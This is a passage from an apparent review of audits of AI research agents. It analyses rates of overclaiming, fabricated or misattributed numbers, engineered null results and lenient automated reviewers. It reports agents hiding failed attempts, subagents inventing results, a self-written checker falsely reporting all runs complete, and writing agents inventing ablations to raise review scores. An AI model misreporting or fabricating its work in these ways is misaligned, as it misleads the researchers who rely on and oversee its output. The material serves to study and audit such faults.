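The workshop's theme and the writing prompt both encouraged a negative paper. Agents have also reported negative results when a positive one would have been easier to publish. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tables was built to handle. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use. An original author then reviewed each agent's paper.

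Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found that the agents began with more marketable claims and gave them up as evidence accumulated. The personas agent had planned to show that traits would transfer to behaviours it had not trained, but dropped this plan after an early test found no effect. It later compared its method with a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. Before the experiment, 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had instead expected the agents to select favourable results or search for significance.

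Each agent could also delegate work to subagents. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught all five before they reached the papers. It had instructions to check the subagents' work, so this is evidence that such an instruction can help, but not that agents check without being told.

The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on data tables tried six approaches on real datasets with mostly artificial changes and ruled them all out within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it changed its goal and argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. The paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent's own reviews were milder than the experts' but also kept recommending rejection. The agent needed a better experiment,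 but it mainly added caveats and narrowed its claims.

A null result supports the claim that a method does not help only if the experiment could have detected the help. Suppose the invented system ran its method and the baseline five times each on dataset A, and both averaged 78.0% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would be:

±2.31 × 0.8 × √(2/5) = ±1.2 points

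The multiplier of 2.31 comes from the t-distribution, which allows for the small number of runs. The result is well within what a true gain of one point could produce. The system would need about eleven runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gain. A checker should ask for the confidence interval whenever a paper reports no effect or calls two methods equally good.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Some of the collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues excluded it from their definition of reward hacking, which covered only papers that deceive a reviewer with an attractive but unsupported claim. Even so, the logs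 are good evidence that agents do not always distort their results to make them look successful.

### Null results that agents brought about themselves

An agent can also stick to a negative conclusion too readily. The audit by Fei and colleagues includes examples. Its 100 tasks came from published research in seven fields. In 70 of them, the agent received the background and an open question, but not the published answer. In the other 30, it had a numerical score to improve. Eight combinations of a model and an agent program attempted each task once, which produced the 800 runs.

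Claude Opus 5 then audited each run using the code, logs and data as well as the report. A second step sorted the problems it found into 45 types, which the researchers had derived from this same collection of runs. These are the types closest to spin, with invented results for comparison:

| Type of failure | Runs | Share of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Found a serious flaw in its own work but did not fix it | 660 | 82.5% |
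| Overclaimed while concealing negative results or failed attempts | 625 | 78.1% |
| Left out a limitation that undermines the findings | 498 | 62.2% |
| Acknowledged contrary evidence, then ignored it in the conclusion | 486 | 60.8% |
| Presented a bug or noise as a discovery | 419 | 52.4% |
| Showed confirmation bias, favouring agreeable data over counterevidence | 258 | 32.2% |
| Invented results | 125 | 15.6% |

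The audit does not separately count switches to a secondary measure. It found metrics that did not reflect the research goal in 68.1% of runs, but that figure includes runs where an agent that had never seen the original paper chose a different measure from the paper's.

The high rates probably overstate how many reports were seriously misleading. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the auditor agreed well with the experts, who had also recorded about 85% of the failures it recorded. But it was instructed to find 25 to 40 distinct problems per run, and a checking program normally rejected any audit with fewer than 28, or with fewer than three about the writing stage, which has only four failure types. An auditor with these quotas is likely to record overclaiming in most reports, even where it is slight.

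Comparisons between models are more informative because every model had the same quota. Claude Opus 4.8 invented results in 3 of its 100 runs, compared with 36 for Qwen3.7-Max, but it overclaimed in 86, the second-highest number among the eight models.

One case of confirmation bias ended in a null result. An agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro tested whether models could detect slipping in simulated signals. It declared its hypothesis refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy. Accuracy had reached 100% in an earlier version of the simulation, which used slips of amplitude 0.4 to 1.2. The later version used slips of about 0.15 and a signal that was weak relative to the noise. In its report, the agent considered whether the simulated data might be harder than real data and wrote, "This is plausible." It then dismissed the possibility with three arguments, none of which addressed the difficulty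 of the data.

Fei and colleagues describe this null as engineered. The change may have had an innocent reason, since a task on which models score 100% cannot show which is better. But a result at one chosen difficulty cannot refute the hypothesis in general. A fair report would plot accuracy against the size of the slip and show where real slips fall on the curve.

Other agents got null results because of how they set up their experiments. One trained a robot-grasping system for 12 epochs on images of 64 by 64 pixels, while the original study had used 139 epochs and images of 4056 by 3040. The system never picked up an object, and the agent declared the hypothesis "falsified in its strong form", although the original had succeeded at least 82% of the time. Another agent built a dataset in which text could contribute little, then concluded that combining text with other data did not help.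 It had noticed the problem in its own review but kept the conclusion.

A checker can test a null result by planting an effect of known size in the data and rerunning the experiment. If the experiment misses the planted effect, its original null result is no evidence that the effect is absent.

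## How often audits find these faults, and how to read their rates

Fei and colleagues' auditor recorded overclaiming in 78% of runs. Another audit recorded misleading comparisons or conclusions in 16% of papers, and a third found overclaims in 3% of the sentences it checked. These rates can all be accurate, because the audits differed in which faults they counted, whether they measured the share of runs, papers or sentences, who or what judged each case, and which systems wrote the papers. A reader should check these four things before using any rate.

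### Claims and papers give different rates

The same audit produced both the lowest rate of overclaiming and one of the highest. In *ScientistCrew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had two people check five AI-written papers by hand. Of 178 claims, 5 (2.8%) were broader than the study supported. Those five claims appeared in four of the papers, so 80% of the papers contained an overclaim.

One of the papers opened its abstract with "Label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", although the study tested only one, logistic regression. Another claimed that a score had not improved, although its table showed an improvement in one setting. The two people also checked 618 numbers and found one wrong, so an audit limited to numbers would have found almost nothing wrong.

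The earlier formula for false positives also works here, if each of a paper's n claims has the same independent chance p of being faulty:

share of papers with a fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being faulty, 18% of papers with 10 claims will contain at least one faulty claim, as will 64% of papers with 50 claims and 98% of papers with 200. A system can therefore lower its paper-level rate by writing papers with fewer claims. In practice, faults cluster in the papers of weaker systems, so the share of papers with a fault is usually lower than these figures.

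The 2.8% is a rough figure, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 6% even if the claims are independent. It also comes from an easier task than most AI scientist systems face, because the two systems in the audit received finished results and only had to write them up. Nguyen and Bagci had built one of these systems.

### Fifteen open problems and nine agents

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much harder test. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished next steps for 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One problem was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm could tolerate before its output failed. Another was to reconstruct functions from fewer measurements than existing methods need.

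Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. For each problem, the agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification of what the new paper had to do. The specification included rules of conduct, for example that every number must trace to a log. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched an agent up to five times if it stopped before it judged its work complete. The agent then submitted its paper, code and logs.

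A language model drafted a list of yes-or-no and graded questions for each problem, and the scientists made 112 edits to the specifications and questions. The questions tested three conditions:

- Integrity: whether the paper is free of fabricated or unverifiable claims. For example, do its numbers match the logs, and does the code do what the text describes?
- Completeness: whether the agent supplied everything the specification required, such as a plan written before the experiments.
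- Sufficiency: whether the work meets the standard the scientist set.

The judge was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that was also one of the nine agents. It graded every paper four times, and a question passed only if at least three gradings passed it. One failed question was enough to fail a condition.

None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 (84%) failed on integrity. The researchers sorted the integrity violations into seven categories, and a paper could fall into several:

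| Integrity violation | Papers | Share of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 | 67% |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | 63% |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | 50% |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 | 17% |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | 16% |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | 11% |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | 1% |

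A careless check can lead to a false claim that work is complete. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one. The model then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the same script. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

The 84% depends heavily on the rule that a paper fails if it fails a single integrity question. *Beyond fabrication*, which re-analysed the released judgments, counted 2,376 of these questions across the 135 papers, or about 18 each. The papers failed 469 of them, so the same judgments give a failure rate of 20% per question and 84% per paper.

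Some of the failures were also fairly small. One paper claimed 400 training epochs where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten seeds where the agent had run nine. These errors could mislead someone trying to repeat the experiment, but they do not necessarily make the result look better. Most papers still failed under a more lenient rule. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the integrity questions to pass, 31 papers passed instead of 21, and 77% still failed.

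The agents also knew the rules in advance, which probably prevented some faults. One agent found late in its work that its method was the worst of five on small measurement budgets. It noted that reporting only the largest budget, where the method won, would have been "exactly the selective reporting the contract forbids". A system without such a rule might have left out the small-budget results.

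### How much of the 84% is overclaiming

The category closest to overclaiming is "misleading comparisons or conclusions". It covers 21 papers, so the rate of overclaiming in this narrow sense is about 16%, not 84%. By coincidence, 21 papers also passed the integrity check, but these are different papers. The rates also differ sharply between agents:

| Agent (15 papers each) | Failed integrity | Numbers contradict evidence | Misreported baselines | Misleading comparisons or conclusions |
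|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 114 | 85 | 15 | 21 |

All 21 papers come from six agents, whose combined rate is 23% (21 of 90). The other three agents had none in 45 papers, and only those three had any papers that passed the integrity check.

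The usual way to express the uncertainty in such a rate is a 95% confidence interval. For a share p of n papers, the Wilson formula gives:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 21/135, n = 135 and z = 1.96, the interval is about 10 to 23%. This is too narrow, because the formula assumes 135 independent papers. In the benchmark, nine agents wrote 15 papers each on the same 15 problems. An agent that misreads one comparison is likely to misread others, and a problem with a confusing baseline can mislead several agents. Treating each agent's rate as a single observation accounts for dependence among an agent's papers, though not among papers on the same problem, and widens the interval to about 6 to 25%.

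Even the wider interval applies only to this mix of agents, which was not a random sample of all AI scientist systems. Adding three more agents as careful as GPT-6 Astra would lower the overall rate even if no agent improved. For a paper by a known model, that model's row is more relevant than the overall rate, but it covers few papers. As a rule of thumb, when an auditor finds no faults in n papers, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, or 20% for 15 papers.

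The 16% may also be too low. The categories group violations of the integrity questions, which are mostly about whether the paper matches the code and logs, so an overclaim that no question covered could easily go unrecorded. The rate could instead be too high, because a judge might call a comparison misleading over a baseline that seems unfair but that a specialist would accept.

Averages that leave out some agents need the same care. Lee and colleagues read the working logs behind 64 papers and found that in 58 of them (91%) the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. They describe the sample as covering all nine agents, but the cases they list come from seven. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three agents with the best integrity results, are missing. All six papers without lenient checking came from the third, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate could be considerably lower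 with the other two included.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

The largest categories in the audit are easy to mistake for invention. To find out where unsupported numbers came from, *Beyond fabrication* had human annotators label 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The annotators traced 158 of the other 211 to the right result and 47 to the wrong source, and could not find the remaining 6 anywhere in the files.

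Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were misattributed. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automated checker had certified, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. The study's weighted figures also imply that about a quarter to a third of all the numbers in the sampled papers lacked the right source, though the sample is small. The other six unsupported numbers were missing, which doesn't prove fabrication, since an agent may have computed a value without saving it.

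One paper reported the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 as its proposed method's result. Others presented a standard deviation as a mean, or one seed's result as the average over several seeds. A reported overhead multiplier of 1.57 matched only a record of a step that took 1.57 seconds.

In the labelled samples, a simple search for the value accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The study therefore built a checker that also looks at context:

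1. It extracts each number from the paper with the surrounding words, or with the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value.
3. It scores how many words each entry's label and file path share with the number's context in the paper.
4. It repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
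5. It certifies the number only if its score passes a fixed threshold and beats the score of every false value.

Of the 85 labelled numbers that the checker certified, 78 (92%) had the right source. But it certified only about a third of the supported numbers, and most of the numbers it left uncertified were also supported. Certification is therefore good evidence that a number's source is correct, while an uncertified number needs further checking rather than rejection. A language model given the same evidence found nearly all the supported numbers, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7.

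The study also ran the checker on 99 whole papers. The checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The gap probably overstates the difference in honesty. The checker finds a third of supported numbers overall, so it must have worked much better on Astra's files to certify 76% of its numbers. The sample included only four of Astra's papers.

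The two methods gave conflicting results for Claude Opus 5.5. It passed slightly more of the official judge's integrity questions than GPT-5.6 Sol (90% against 89%), but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. One likely reason is that the judge had only about 2.4 questions per paper on whether numbers could be traced, so it mostly examined headline results. Opus 5.5 may have reported those more carefully than the rest, though this is a hypothesis in the study.

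### A second judge passed twice as many papers

The official judge was consistent, changing its integrity verdict between gradings for only 11 of the 135 papers. But a consistent judge can still be too strict or too lenient, and GPT-6 Astra had graded its own papers, which received the best results.

*Beyond fabrication* therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same questions and grading rules. Opus passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed 6. Opus passed 7 papers that the judge had failed and failed 1 that the judge had passed.

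Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and those using open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) third. This is some evidence that OpenAI's lead was not just due to a model favouring its own work. Opus, an Anthropic model, was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference between groups could be due to chance. The two judges also ran in different software, so it is unclear how much of their disagreement came from the models themselves.

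No human has settled the disputed questions, so we do not know which judge was more accurate. The scientists behind the problems read some of the papers and agreed with the official judge on whether each one had achieved its scientific goal. That supports the judge's verdicts on scientific success, but not its verdicts on integrity. A reader can trust the ranking of agents more than the 84% failure rate. But even if twice as many papers passed across the whole benchmark, 69% would still fail.

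### Fabricated and invalid results

Two other audits report high rates that people could easily quote as rates of overclaiming. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues examined 144 AI-written papers that came with code. Claude Code, an AI coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, treated each numerical result and figure label as a claim and compared it with the code and logs. If reading was not enough, the agent ran the experiments.

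The audit uses "fabrication" for any mismatch between the paper and its code, or between reported and reproduced results. Some of these cases are fabrication in the ordinary sense. In one, an evaluation script set a success rate of 0.85 and added random noise, and the paper reported the output as a measured 85.5%. But the category also includes formulas the system implemented wrongly and other programming errors, which a careful human might make too.

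The papers came from three AI scientist systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference whose submissions had AI as the main author, with some human involvement:

| Source | Papers | Claims | Claims with a fabrication | Claims the agent could not verify | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 1,352 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 1,271 | 14% | 3.6% | 43.3% |
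| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 530 | 51% | 7.4% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 12% | 68.5% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 53.6% | 16.5% | 81.5% |

The claim-level rates run from 0.4% to 53.6%, and the paper-level rates from 10.0% to 81.5%. According to the audit's text, MLR-Agent is the source with the highest claim-level rate, but in the audit's chart the rate for rejected conference papers is slightly higher.

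The fabrication rate for the accepted papers depends on which claims are counted. Overall, 12% of their claims had a fabrication, a lower rate than The AI Scientist's, but the coding agent could not verify 68.5% of the claims, often for lack of code. Among the claims it could settle, about 37% had a fabrication. An author could lower the published rate by withholding code, because claims that would have been marked "fabricated" would become "unverifiable".

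Of the 54 conference papers, 38 (70.4%) had at least one fabrication. This is not the rate for the whole conference, because Chen and colleagues took all 27 accepted papers with code and a sample of 27 rejected ones, which gives the two groups equal weight. If the conference rejected most of its submissions, the overall rate would be closer to the 81.5% found among rejected papers.

Claude Code, the coding agent, rarely raised false alarms. On 30 papers, human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications it reported. They did not search for fabrications it had missed, but a second coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, reported 337 in the same papers, and the experts confirmed 270. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in a similar way, Claude Code missed at least 128 fabrications and found at most 53%. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code because false accusations matter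 more than missed fabrications in this kind of audit. That is reasonable, but it means their published rates are probably too low.

MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of open-ended machine learning research, found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of its tasks with coding agents, according to Lee and colleagues. The judge was a language model given the paper, code and logs. The agents tested are several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

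Both audits check whether a paper's results are genuine and valid, not whether the paper overclaims. The invented classification paper could pass either audit, because every number in its table is correct and the phrase "consistently improves accuracy" contains no number to check. A paper could also draw a modest conclusion from a fabricated result.

### The rates side by side

*ScientistOne* reran the submitted solutions behind papers from five systems, and for the worst system the reported score matched the rerun in only 42% of papers. Its framework requires evidence for conclusions such as "outperforms baseline by 5%", but none of its four checks tests those conclusions. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026), SciIntegrity-Bench found failures or flawed output in 34.2% of 231 runs. Its designers built the tasks as integrity dilemmas, so that rate measures behaviour under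 temptation and isn't comparable with rates from ordinary research tasks.

| Audit | Unit | Judge | Systems | Fault counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Paper | GPT-6 Astra, four gradings | Nine agents, 2026 | Any integrity violation | 84% (114 of 135) |
| Lee and colleagues | Paper | GPT-6 Astra, four gradings | Nine agents, 2026 | Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 16% (21 of 135) |
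| Fei and colleagues | Run | Claude Opus 5, told to find 25 to 40 problems | Eight model and program combinations | Overclaiming while concealing negative results or failed attempts | 78% (625 of 800) |
| Nguyen and Bagci | Claim | Two people | Two systems writing up finished results | Claim wider than the study | 2.8% (5 of 178) |
| Nguyen and Bagci | Paper | Two people | Two systems writing up finished results | At least one such claim | 80% (4 of 5) |
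| *Beyond fabrication* | Unsupported number | Human annotators | 18 papers from *Into the Unknown* | Number taken from the wrong source | 81%, weighted |
| Chen and colleagues | Claim | Claude Code | Three systems and a conference | Mismatch with code or results | 0.4 to 53.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Paper | Claude Code | Three systems and a conference | At least one such mismatch | 10.0 to 81.5% |
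| MLR-Bench | Task | Language model with code and logs | Coding agents, 2025 | Fabricated or invalidated results | About 80% |
| *ScientistOne* | Paper | Rerun of the solution | Five systems | Reported score does not match | Up to 58% |

Only the rows with narrower fault descriptions from Lee, Fei, and Nguyen and Bagci are about overclaiming, and their paper-level or run-level rates range from 16 to 80%. Differences between the judges probably explain much of that range. Fei and colleagues' auditor had a quota of problems to find, which encouraged it to record slight overclaims. Lee and colleagues' judge answered a fixed list of questions, most of them about other faults. The two people in Nguyen and Bagci's audit checked every claim for excessive scope, so one sentence that claimed too much was enough to count a paper. Developers can learn most by comparing two versions of a system using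 the same judge, tasks and definition of the fault.

### What these audits have not measured

None of these audits includes a matched human comparison, in which people write papers on the same problems and the same judge grades them by the same rules. The nearest human figure in *Beyond fabrication* comes from statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. But statcheck tests whether a paper contradicts itself, while the audits of AI systems test whether a paper contradicts its files. Human researchers seldom publish all their logs, so an auditor usually cannot check their papers against their files.

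To compare AI-written and human-written papers fairly, researchers could give human teams some of the 15 problems from *Into the Unknown*, require the same logs, and not tell the judge who wrote each paper. Until someone does this, the 84% shows that the AI-written papers were unreliable by a strict standard, but not that they were less reliable than human ones.

The audits also do not give separate rates for overclaims of direction, size, scope, cause and comparison, or measure misleading figures. Chen and colleagues' coding agent checks whether the code supports what a figure is supposed to show, but this check would not expose a truncated axis or a missing error bar. Luo and colleagues' experiment with logs suggests that an auditor who sees only the manuscript would probably also miss many of the selected results.

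The annotators in *Beyond fabrication* recorded where each misattributed number came from, but not whether the mistake made the paper's method look better. Mostly flattering errors would suggest a tendency to oversell, since careless copying should produce errors in both directions. An auditor could test for overselling by replacing each wrong number with the right one and counting how often the paper's claim became weaker.

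## Whether automated reviewers reward overclaiming

An automated reviewer's score usually depends only on the manuscript, unlike an integrity audit. A pipeline that relies on this score could encourage overclaiming in three ways. The reviewer might give higher scores to papers that make stronger claims. The writing model might add unsupported claims when it responds to the reviewer's criticisms. Or the pipeline might choose an inflated draft over a more accurate one because it scored higher. Each needs its own evidence. For example, a reviewer might not give higher scores for bold wording but still ask for experiments that the writing model then invents.

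### Stronger wording and higher scores

To show that a reviewer rewards stronger claims, an experiment has to change the claims and leave the rest of the paper alone. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* They added exaggerated sentences, but no new data, to the abstract and conclusion of one paper, and had GPT-4o review each version five times. The original scored 85, 85, 87, 87 and 85 out of 100, an average of 85.8. The exaggerated version scored 85, 92, 92, 85 and 88, an average of 88.4.

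Li, Hu and colleagues concluded that exaggerated language influences language models, but their results are only weak evidence for this. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.7 to 6.9 points, so the true effect could be zero. The test also covered only one paper and one model, which is now old. The design isolates the strength of the claims fairly well, but the exaggerated version was also longer, so we would need a third version with neutral sentences added to know whether the exaggeration mattered.

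*Style over Substance?* (2026), a much larger experiment, compares 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 with more confident and less confident rewrites. All six automated reviewers scored the less confident versions below the originals. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the more confident versions above the originals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them below, and the other two showed no significant difference.

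The reviewers therefore consistently penalized caution, but whether they rewarded boldness varied by reviewer. This is a problem for a pipeline designed to avoid overclaiming, because the usual way to fix an overclaim is to add a qualification. However, a confident statement of a well-supported result is not an overclaim, so this experiment measures the effect of tone more directly than the effect of unsupported claims.

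Claims of novelty show a similar pattern. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, summarise an experiment by M. Li and colleagues (2026) on 120 ICLR submissions. Scores generally fell when the claims of novelty were more cautious and rose when they were more assertive, though the effects varied among the five reviewers. In Kousha and Thelwall's own study, ChatGPT scored the abstracts of about 99,000 journal articles from Britain's 2021 research assessment. Abstracts with a stock phrase claiming novelty scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on a scale of one to four. Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and articles that claim to be new may really be more original.

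The best-known rewriting experiment, reported in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), changed presentation in general. Language models rewrote 60 ICLR papers without running new experiments. Four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models made 24 conditions. The rewritten papers scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a scale of 1 to 10, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every condition.

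We cannot attribute that gain to bolder claims. The rewriting models had the reviews of the original papers, so they could clear up confusing passages as well as promote the results. Baumann and colleagues counted words and found that the rewrites used more emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust", but also more cautious ones, such as "may" and "suggests". Some rewrites also added interpretations that the experiments did not support. The average of 0.45 covers all these changes, so it shows that presentation affects the score but not how much of the effect comes from overclaiming.

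### Papers with predicted results

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, compared whole papers by different authors. They took 100 human-written ICLR papers and had an AI system write a matching paper from the keywords of each. To save money, the AI system predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. Its predicted improvements could be no larger than those in the matching human paper. Three automated reviewers then scored both sets from 1 to 10, with an average of 6 counting as acceptance:

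| Reviewer | Human papers, mean score | AI papers, mean score | Difference | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | +0.33 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | +0.17 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | +0.14 | 47% | 71% |

On average, all three reviewers favored the papers that were not based on any experiments. The reviewers received only the manuscripts, so they could not detect this.

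In the 15 pairs where the scores most favoured the AI-written paper, people more often preferred the human-written one. Thirteen annotators with graduate-level training in computer science compared the papers without knowing who had written which, and two of them judged each pair. They chose the human paper in 56.7% of the judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%, and called the rest a tie.

With only 30 judgments, a majority of that size could easily be chance, so the study doesn't establish that people prefer the human papers. Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps also made disagreement more likely, because some of those gaps were probably large by luck. But the annotators did not clearly favour the AI papers, as they should have if the scores had reflected quality as people see it.

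The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the strength of the claims, because the papers also differed in their ideas, results, length and vocabulary. Another part of the study is more relevant to overclaiming. Li, Gu and colleagues took papers that expose the failures or risks of AI models, and paired each with a paper that proposed a new method and had received the same score from human reviewers. The automated reviewers scored the papers about failures 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. A paper about a model's failures differs from a paper with a null result, but a reviewer with this tendency might well push a pipeline towards more positive papers.

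### How little the evidence affects the score

A small bonus for bold wording could be tolerable if the reviewer deducted more for claims that the evidence contradicts. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) tested whether reviewers penalize numbers that contradict the rest of a paper. They introduced such contradictions by changing five numbers in the text of each of 60 recent papers. Three Claude models then reviewed both versions.

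More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For the two smaller models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the drop was smaller than the typical difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper. Nguyen and Bagci take the quotations as a sign that the reviewers saw the errors. This may be too generous, because the count would also include reviews that repeated a wrong number in their summary without questioning it. Reviewers also often mention a flawed figure without noticing that it contradicts the text.

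Another version of each paper had no experiments section and no tables. Removing them lowered the score by about 6 points with Opus 5.5, the largest model, and by about 2.5 with Sonnet 5.5, but did not lower it at all with Haiku 5.5. A reviewer whose score hardly changes when all the evidence is removed can't be relied on to keep a paper's claims within its evidence.

### Lenient and strict reviewers

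Reviewers also differ in how generous they are overall, which is easy to confuse with rewarding overclaims. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, measured this generosity for 12 models on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. For each model they calculated:

rating gap = average of (model's rating − mean human rating of the same paper)

A positive gap means that the model over-rates papers. Most models over-rated them, most strikingly Llama-3.3-70B, with gaps of 1.50 points at ICLR 2023, 1.81 at ICLR 2025 and 2.43 at NeurIPS 2022, all on 10-point scales. GPT-5.4 under-rated papers at the two ICLR conferences, by 0.45 and 0.54 points, and GPT-5.4-mini under-rated papers at all three conferences. Automated reviewers are therefore not lenient as a class.

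If a reviewer adds the same amount to every paper's score, its leniency does not affect which of two drafts it prefers. Leniency matters when the pipeline stops revising at a fixed score. Suppose that score is 6, and human reviewers would give a paper 4.5. If the average gaps at ICLR 2025 applied to this paper, Llama-3.3-70B would give it about 6.3 and the pipeline would stop. GPT-5.4 would give it about 4.0 and the pipeline would continue. A strict reviewer can therefore lead to more rounds of revision, and each round is another chance to add an unsupported claim.

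In practice, the gap varies between papers. Li, Xiong and colleagues found that the models over-rated weak papers in particular. This brings the scores of weak and strong papers closer together, so noise and wording have more influence on which paper ranks higher. A mild review can still give the right verdict, as the agents' own reviews did in the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues.

### Invented experiments in answer to a review

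*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, in which developers describe their own reviewer-scored pipeline, gives the clearest account of revision going wrong. The pipeline, built mainly at the University of Tokyo, starts from a published paper and its code. It tries changes until one beats the original method, runs ablations, and writes a paper about the result. It then revises the manuscript in three rounds. Part of the feedback comes from the automated reviewers of the two Sakana systems, which run on GPT-4o.

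When the reviewer complained that a paper had too few ablation studies, the writing agent often invented some, and the review score then went up. The developers do not report how much the score rose or how often this happened.

The reviewer's criticism was reasonable, and real ablations would have improved the paper. But the reviewer had no access to the result files, so it could not distinguish real ablations from invented ones. A pipeline can therefore reward fabrication even if its reviewer does not favor exaggerated language.

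The developers tried two fixes. They told the writing agent not to invent data when a comment asked for an experiment or comparison it could not supply, and they gave it structured summaries that detailed each experiment's settings and results. The summaries were particularly important because the agent tended to keep inventing results, despite the instruction, unless it had enough correct information to write about. Separately, the system began converting its ablation results into finished tables automatically, which greatly reduced copying errors.

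These fixes worked only partly. At least two of the three papers the developers released described auxiliary experiments that were never run. These inventions tended to appear in the ablations and analysis, where errors are harder to notice than in the main results and even a human reviewer might miss them. The writing agent also read more into figures than they showed, exaggerating how well its method worked. When the method did better in a table, the agent wrote plausible explanations that had no basis in the experiments.

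Some of the gains were false before the writing began. One starting paper was about telling images of known classes from images of unknown ones. The test program processed the images in batches that each contained only one of the two kinds. The coding agent often adjusted the scores using statistics from the whole batch, so the adjustment depended on which kind of image the batch contained, which made the method look better than it was. An expert in the field could spot the mistake immediately, but the agent kept making it because it was searching for higher performance.

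A reviewer with access only to the manuscript would have a much harder time. The developers submitted papers by an earlier version of the system to Agents4Science, where the reviewers were also AI models. The reviewers called the work technically sound and praised its comprehensive ablations, but rejected the papers for reasons such as small improvements and too few comparisons with other methods. These criticisms were fair, but a reader can make them without checking whether an experiment took place.

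### Criticisms that disappear without a repair

A pipeline's developer might measure progress by counting how many criticisms disappear after a revision. *LLM-REVal* checks this measure on 22 papers that a language model had revised in response to automated reviews. It finds 230 criticisms that appeared in the reviews of the originals but not in the reviews of the revised versions.

Of the 230 criticisms, 56 asked for things that rewriting could not supply, such as new baselines. For the other 174, annotators compared the two versions of each paper and found that the revision had addressed 81. In total, 149 of the 230 (65%) disappeared even though nobody had fixed the problem. Automated reviews vary from one run to the next, so a reviewer may fail to repeat a criticism. Requests that rewriting cannot satisfy can also lead a writing agent to invent something.

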